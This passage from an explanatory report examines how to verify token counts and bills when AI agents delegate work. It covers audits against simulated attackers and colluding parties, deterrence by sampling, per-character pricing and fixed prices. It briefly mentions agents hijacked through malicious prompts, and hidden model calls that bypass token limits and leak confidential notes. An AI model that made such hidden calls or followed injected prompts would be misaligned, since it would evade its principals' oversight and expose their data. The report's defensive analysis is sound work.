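To test security, the researchers simulated 100 attackers, each with up to 16 attempts to get a false bill past the audit. The attackers could sign new records with the keys of the agent software and the gateway, and in some tests with the provider's key as well. They duplicated or removed receipts, changed totals, substituted models and combined evidence from different calls. After each failure, they learned which check had caught them.

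TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attack attempts and accepted 100 honest bills. A basic log that only authenticated individual records accepted the first attack in all 100 cases. But SignedLogPlus, a simpler alternative to TokenProv, also rejected all 1,600 attempts. It checks the handoffs and matches receipts to calls using records that the parties disclose to the auditor, without TokenProv's provider assurance. The results are good evidence for joint signatures and matching, but they don't show that the rest of TokenProv adds protection against these attacks. SignedLogPlus was also slightly faster, by about 12 milliseconds per request for the smallest model.

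In every attack, the researchers kept the user's authorization and the independently held handoffs intact. They tested what happens when such a handoff is missing in separate trials, in which several parties colluded:

| Colluding parties | What they did | Contradicting handoff | False records accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and provider | Submitted evidence from a different call | Signed by the agent software and the gateway | 0 of 500 |
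| Agent software and gateway | Hid a call | None | 500 of 500 |
| All three | Agreed on a consistent set of records | None | 500 of 500 |

When the gateway and provider colluded, the audit also narrowed the fault to those two parties. This protects an honest document firm, whose copy of the handoff contradicts the false evidence. Du and colleagues prove that any bill passing the audit is correct relative to the authenticated evidence. In the other two cases, the evidence contained nothing to contradict the records.

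The document firm runs the agent software, so the investment firm is most exposed to collusion between the document firm and the gateway's operator. If the document firm also runs the gateway, it can hide a call on its own. The investment firm would do better to choose the gateway itself.

A hidden call, like a call made outside a gateway, can break the token limit or expose the confidential notes without affecting the bill. If the provider also colludes, the bill can be false too, and only a proof or attestation covering the model's execution could expose an inflated count.

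## Costs, incentives and the choice between measures

A proof could expose an inflated count even if every other party had agreed to hide it, but Sable's proof of one long reply cost more than the whole budget for the quarterly report summary. Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on how much a violation would hurt the investment firm and how much the document firm would gain from it.

### Six measures compared

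In the table, the checker is the investment firm or an auditor acting for it. The delay and storage figures come from tests of different systems, so they show rough sizes but can't be used to rank the measures.

| | Client check | Outside audit | Runtime enforcement | Self-signed receipts | Attested or proved receipts | Billing integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker observes | The result, its arrival time and the delegate's figures | Replies to test requests, and the charges | Calls that pass through the enforcer | The delegate's figures, with a signature | Evidence about the model's computation | The payer's usage record, or an agreed price |
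| Whom the checker must trust | The delegate | The auditor and the source of any reference figures | The enforcer's operator and the provider | The delegate | The chip maker and code reviewers, or the proof system | The provider or platform |
| Who must cooperate | The delegate | Nobody for simple tests; the provider for access to a closed model | The delegate | The delegate | The provider | The delegate, and any platform |
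| Which violations remain | False counts and hidden breaches | Rare or slight misreporting | Calls by another route; waste | False counts; missing receipts | Omitted calls; waste | Calls on other accounts; waste or poor quality |
| Delay | Under a microsecond | None on ordinary work | Under a millisecond, or about a second with exact token counts | About a millisecond | Under a millisecond to sign in a TEE; minutes for a proof | Minutes before usage data appear |
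| Storage | About 500 bytes per task | Test records | Balances and call logs | Up to about 2 KB per receipt | Up to 135 MiB per proof | Up to 140 KiB per request |
| Engineering burden | Three comparisons | Test requests and statistics | A gateway on every route | Keys and a shared format | Special hardware or a proof system | Separate keys and caps, or a settlement protocol |
| Loss of privacy | None | The auditor may see hidden reasoning | The operator sees every prompt | Outsiders may guess hashed text | A party that re-runs the model sees the full text | The payer sees the delegate's usage |

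The best evidence about token use comes from the provider, which isn't a party to the delegation contract and doesn't have to offer attestations or proofs.

### Computing time and agreement between organisations

Most of these delays are small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. The benchmarks don't measure the work of getting several organisations to adopt the same keys, formats and dispute rules.

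TokenProv, the protocol for checking a platform's bill, adds little delay but requires a lot of setup. The investment firm has to specify in its authorization which outcomes it will pay for and when evidence is due. The provider has to register fingerprints of its model, tokenizer and serving rules on a shared ledger. The document firm, the gateway's operator and the provider all need signing keys and have to keep their records until the audit period ends. A large provider has little reason to do this for one investment firm's five-cent tasks.

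The firms' contract also has to determine who pays when a TokenProv audit leaves several parties possibly at fault or assigns no blame. When an audit rejects a bill, the auditor reports the first check that failed and which parties could have caused the failure. Du and colleagues planted faults in 2,500 trials, and the auditor identified the right stage every time. In some trials it narrowed the possible causes to the agent software, but in others they also included the gateway and the provider. If evidence is missing at the deadline, the audit is incomplete and assigns no blame.

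Companies that all support signed receipts may still need to agree on what the receipts record. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* proposes receipts that record an action's outcome and actual charge, while receipts from a system called AgentBound record only a policy decision.

LDP's contract avoids most of this work, since the investment firm can start sending contracts without waiting for every delegate to upgrade.

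### When audits deter false reports

A delegator that can't afford to check every task can check a random sample and penalize the false reports it finds. Suppose a false report gains the delegate an amount *g* if the delegator doesn't detect it. With probability *q* the delegator does detect it, in which case the delegate loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. The delegate's average profit from the false report is

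(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative:

*qF* > (1 − *q*)*g*

This assumes that the delegate cares only about average profit, can't tell which reports the delegator will audit, and always pays the penalty when caught. It also assumes that the delegate is never penalized for an honest report. If a caught delegate could keep its gain, the condition would be *qF* > *g*.

Suppose the investment firm pays $0.05 for a summary that stays within 6,000 tokens and nothing for one that doesn't. The document firm has already used 8,200 tokens. An honest report earns it nothing, while a false report of 5,900 earns $0.05, so *g* is $0.05. The investment firm has the right to inspect the provider's usage record for a random 5% of tasks. An inspection exposes a false report 80% of the time, since the document firm may have made some calls through another account. The detection probability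 is therefore 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the penalty must exceed

$0.05 × 0.96 / 0.04 = $1.20

This is 24 times the price of the summary, because a firm that always lies makes an average of 24 undetected false reports before it is first caught. With a $2 penalty, the document firm loses an average of 3.2 cents per false report.

If the investment firm has no evidence except the report itself, *q* is zero and no penalty is large enough. Sampling lowers the cost of using good evidence, but it can't replace that evidence.

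If the inspections are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *n* false reports is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 0.04, the chance of catching at least one false report is 56% if there are 20 and 98% if there are 100. But a high chance of discovery doesn't guarantee deterrence. If the penalty were $0.50 and the investment firm kept hiring the document firm, 100 false reports would still earn the document firm an average of $2.80.

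Guo and colleagues also rely on sampling in IMMACULATE, their audit for closed models. To protect honest providers, their auditor tolerates up to three suspicious responses among 3,000 audits a day. They estimate that an honest provider would fail the audit on fewer than one day in 10 million, while one that cheated on 10% of requests would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day. If it kept cheating at that rate, its chance of passing every day for 30 days would be at most 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000.

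The investment firm should be similarly careful about false accusations. If it wrongly accused an honest firm in 1% of inspections, a $2 penalty would cost the honest firm an average of 0.1 cents per summary, which it would probably add to its price.

### New identities and capped liability

Rewriting the condition as *q* > *g*/(*g* + *F*) shows how many tasks the investment firm must inspect when the delegate has less to lose. In the table, the gain stays at $0.05 and inspections succeed 80% of the time.

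| What the delegate loses if caught | Detection probability needed | Share of tasks to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A contract penalty of $2.00 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| A deposit of $0.50 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| A new identity that costs $0.10 | 33.3% | 41.7% |

The last row describes a delegate that can return under a new name after being caught. Its penalty is the cost of the new identity plus the value of the reputation it leaves behind. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that the market for model services increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

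A deposit helps because the delegate pays it before it can cheat. In the example, a deposit of more than $1.20 would deter even a delegate that planned to lie until it was caught and then disappear. But this works only if the investment firm inspects promptly. If it inspects once a month, the delegate could deliver hundreds of summaries and withdraw its deposit before anyone looks at the records.

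A cap on total liability has a similar effect. Suppose the document firm makes 1,000 false reports. On average, the investment firm detects 40 of them and misses 960, which earn the document firm $48. At $2 each, the penalties come to $80, so cheating loses money. If the contract caps the document firm's total liability at $10, cheating earns it about $38.

### Charging by the character

The parties can reduce the gain from a false report by changing the pricing instead of raising the penalty. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider providers that report splitting a text into more tokens than the model generated, and prove that charging by the character removes the incentive to do so.

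Suppose two ways of splitting the same text into tokens have different prices. Whenever the model generates the cheaper one, the provider can report the more expensive one at no cost to itself. A pricing rule that never rewards this misreporting must therefore give every split of the same text the same price.

Second, one possible split consists entirely of single characters. If the bill is the sum of its tokens' prices, the price of any text must then equal the sum of the prices of its characters:

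price of text = Σ (occurrences of character *c*) × (price of *c*)

If a provider charges the same price for every character, the bill is that price times the number of characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it costs the same whether the provider reports two tokens or four.

To estimate how much providers could overcharge without this rule, the researchers wrote a program that splits tokens into shorter ones. They assumed the provider must disclose the model's next-token probabilities, so the program reports a longer split only if the model could plausibly have generated it. Plausibility depends on the top-*p* setting, which limits the model to its most likely next tokens, whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. On 600 prompts with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a provider using the program could overcharge by up to 11.2% with *p* at 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90.

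These results used a temperature of 1.3, which makes a model's choices more random than usual. The method works mainly at temperatures above 1, so the figures may overstate the risk for routine summaries. But a provider that discloses no probabilities doesn't have to keep its splits plausible, and could overcharge by more.

Competition can strengthen the incentive to overreport tokens. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn the same from each reply while appearing cheaper, and so attract more customers.

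An honest provider can switch to charging per character by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character in its past replies. Its average margin stays about the same, but individual replies become more or less profitable. The researchers found that a provider with a 20% margin before the switch would still make a profit on 92.4% of the Llama model's replies. The unprofitable replies would mainly be in languages such as Russian and Chinese, which need more tokens per character. Customers who use those languages would pay less than before.

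The rule doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because the provider could invent a character count as easily as a token count. Artola Velasco and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider could still make its model wordier.

### Honest counts of excessive reasoning

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, analyze providers that count correctly but choose how much computation to spend on each answer. In their example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and providers charge 25% more than their costs. The better of two providers can run its model in two ways:

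| Setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Provider's profit | User's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.06 | $1.09 |
| More reasoning | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 |

The competing provider can offer the user a gain of at most 38 cents, so the user stays with the better provider in both cases. The better provider therefore chooses more reasoning, which quadruples its profit but reduces the combined benefit to provider and user from $1.15 to $0.80.

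In simulated markets built from 12 open models, the best achievable total benefit was up to 19% higher than what the market reached. That figure depends on assumptions about profit margins and the value of accuracy, but the incentive exists even if no one misreports.

They propose an auction in which providers bid a price and a quality level. The user chooses the best combination and pays the value of the winner's quality minus the gain the runner-up offered. Each provider does best by choosing the amount of reasoning with the highest value after costs. In the example, the user would pay $0.90 for the 70% setting. The total benefit would return to $1.15, but the user's share would be $0.50, slightly less than before. The auction needs a platform that can verify quality, which is easier for mathematics than for summaries.

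### Fixed prices and the temptation to cut quality

A seller that charges a fixed price per task earns nothing extra by adding reasoning or reporting reasoning it didn't do. But it has an incentive to skimp on reasoning, because it keeps whatever it saves on computation.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compared the metered bill with the cost of computation on 106 programming tasks. Their service generated either one or eight candidate answers and delivered the first that passed a set of screening tests. When it handled tasks one at a time, going from one candidate to eight multiplied the metered bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost of computation by only 1.3 to 2.0. Metered pricing therefore rewards the provider for generating extra candidates, while under a fixed price they only add to the provider's costs.

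Feng and Stiller fed such measurements into a model of a firm that sells answers and shares its revenue with a cloud company. For Qwen3.8 with thinking off, Feng and Stiller's model predicts that the firm will generate eight candidates under metered pricing and one under a fixed price. In one set of runs, the eight-candidate service delivered 19 more correct answers across the 106 tasks, but also eight more incorrect ones. Neither price is always better, because the extra candidates are worth their cost, ignoring waiting time, only if a correct answer is worth more than about 10 cents plus 42% of the cost of a wrong one. If a wrong answer costs the user $1, the threshold is about 52 cents. The study didn't observe a real market, so the sellers' choices are only predictions.

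A fixed price helps the investment firm because quality is easier to check than token use. The firm has both the report and the summary, so it can look for missing figures without the document firm's help. A document firm that read only half of the 4,000-token report would save about 1.7 cents. With the same 4% chance of detection, a penalty of just over $0.40 would be enough to deter this, a third of the penalty needed to deter false token counts.

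Feng and Stiller also find that a seller paid a fixed price has no financial reason to prefer less computation if it bears none of the extra computing cost. The investment firm could create this situation by paying a fixed fee and supplying the provider key. The document firm would then gain nothing from misreporting tokens or using too few, but it would also have no reason to avoid waste, so the key would need a spending cap.

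### Agents inside one company

If both agents belong to the investment firm, there is a strong case for the simple client check. The firm pays for the tokens whatever the delegate reports, and neither agent's team profits from a false count, so the gain *g* is close to zero. Most remaining overruns are accidents, which an honest unsigned report would show as well as a signed one.

The check is also easy to introduce and has little that can fail, since it needs no keys, ledger or outside agreement. Prakash describes the contract as a way to express intent and support auditing, not as a defence against adversaries, and that is usually enough inside one company. A mandatory gateway would add a component whose failure could stop every agent, and proofs would guard against dishonest delegates, which the firm has no reason to expect.

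The firm should still fix the gaps in the check. Its agents should copy the provider's count instead of making their own estimate, and its client should reject results that don't include that count. Since the firm holds the provider account, it can compare each month's reports with the bill. It also needs a spending cap or a shared counter to stop runaway loops.

This argument is weaker if departments pay each other for work, because they then have a reason to misreport it. It fails if an attacker hijacks an agent through a malicious prompt, because a hijacked agent doesn't respond to the firm's incentives. Agents that read untrusted material or handle confidential notes should work behind a gateway that limits their tools.

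### A contracted outside firm

An outside document firm has its own profits to protect, but it also has a legal identity and future business to lose, so penalties are most practical here. If the investment firm only wants to control its costs, a fixed price with random quality checks is the simplest arrangement. The two firms don't need a common receipt format, and the document firm can keep its prompts private.

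If the token count itself matters, the investment firm should supply the provider key or require the document firm to use a gateway that the investment firm chooses. If the document firm insists on using its own account, the contract can include the inspection right and penalty from the worked example. Signed reports are worth adding as evidence in case of a dispute.

None of this shows what the document firm does with confidential notes. The investment firm can remove the notes from the task or run the document firm's agent on its own machines. Otherwise it has to rely on the contract, and on a lawsuit if it learns of a leak.

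### An open market of unknown agents

In an open market, a delegate may have no assets to seize and no reputation to protect. The client then gains little from checking the delegate's token count or having the delegate sign it. Checks on the result itself still work because they don't depend on who the delegate is.

The investment firm should therefore buy small tasks at fixed prices and keep the payment in escrow until the summary passes its checks. If it can't price the work in advance, it can limit its loss from any one delegate by authorizing a maximum payment or paying in small steps. Deposits can deter cheating if they exceed what a delegate could gain from it before an inspection.

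Attestations and proofs are most useful in this market, because they can replace a reputation that the delegate doesn't have. For a five-cent summary, though, they would usually cost more or take more setup than the task justifies. The investment firm shouldn't send confidential notes to an unknown agent unless the whole agent runs in an environment that the firm controls or can verify, since neither a low price nor a deposit can undo a leak.
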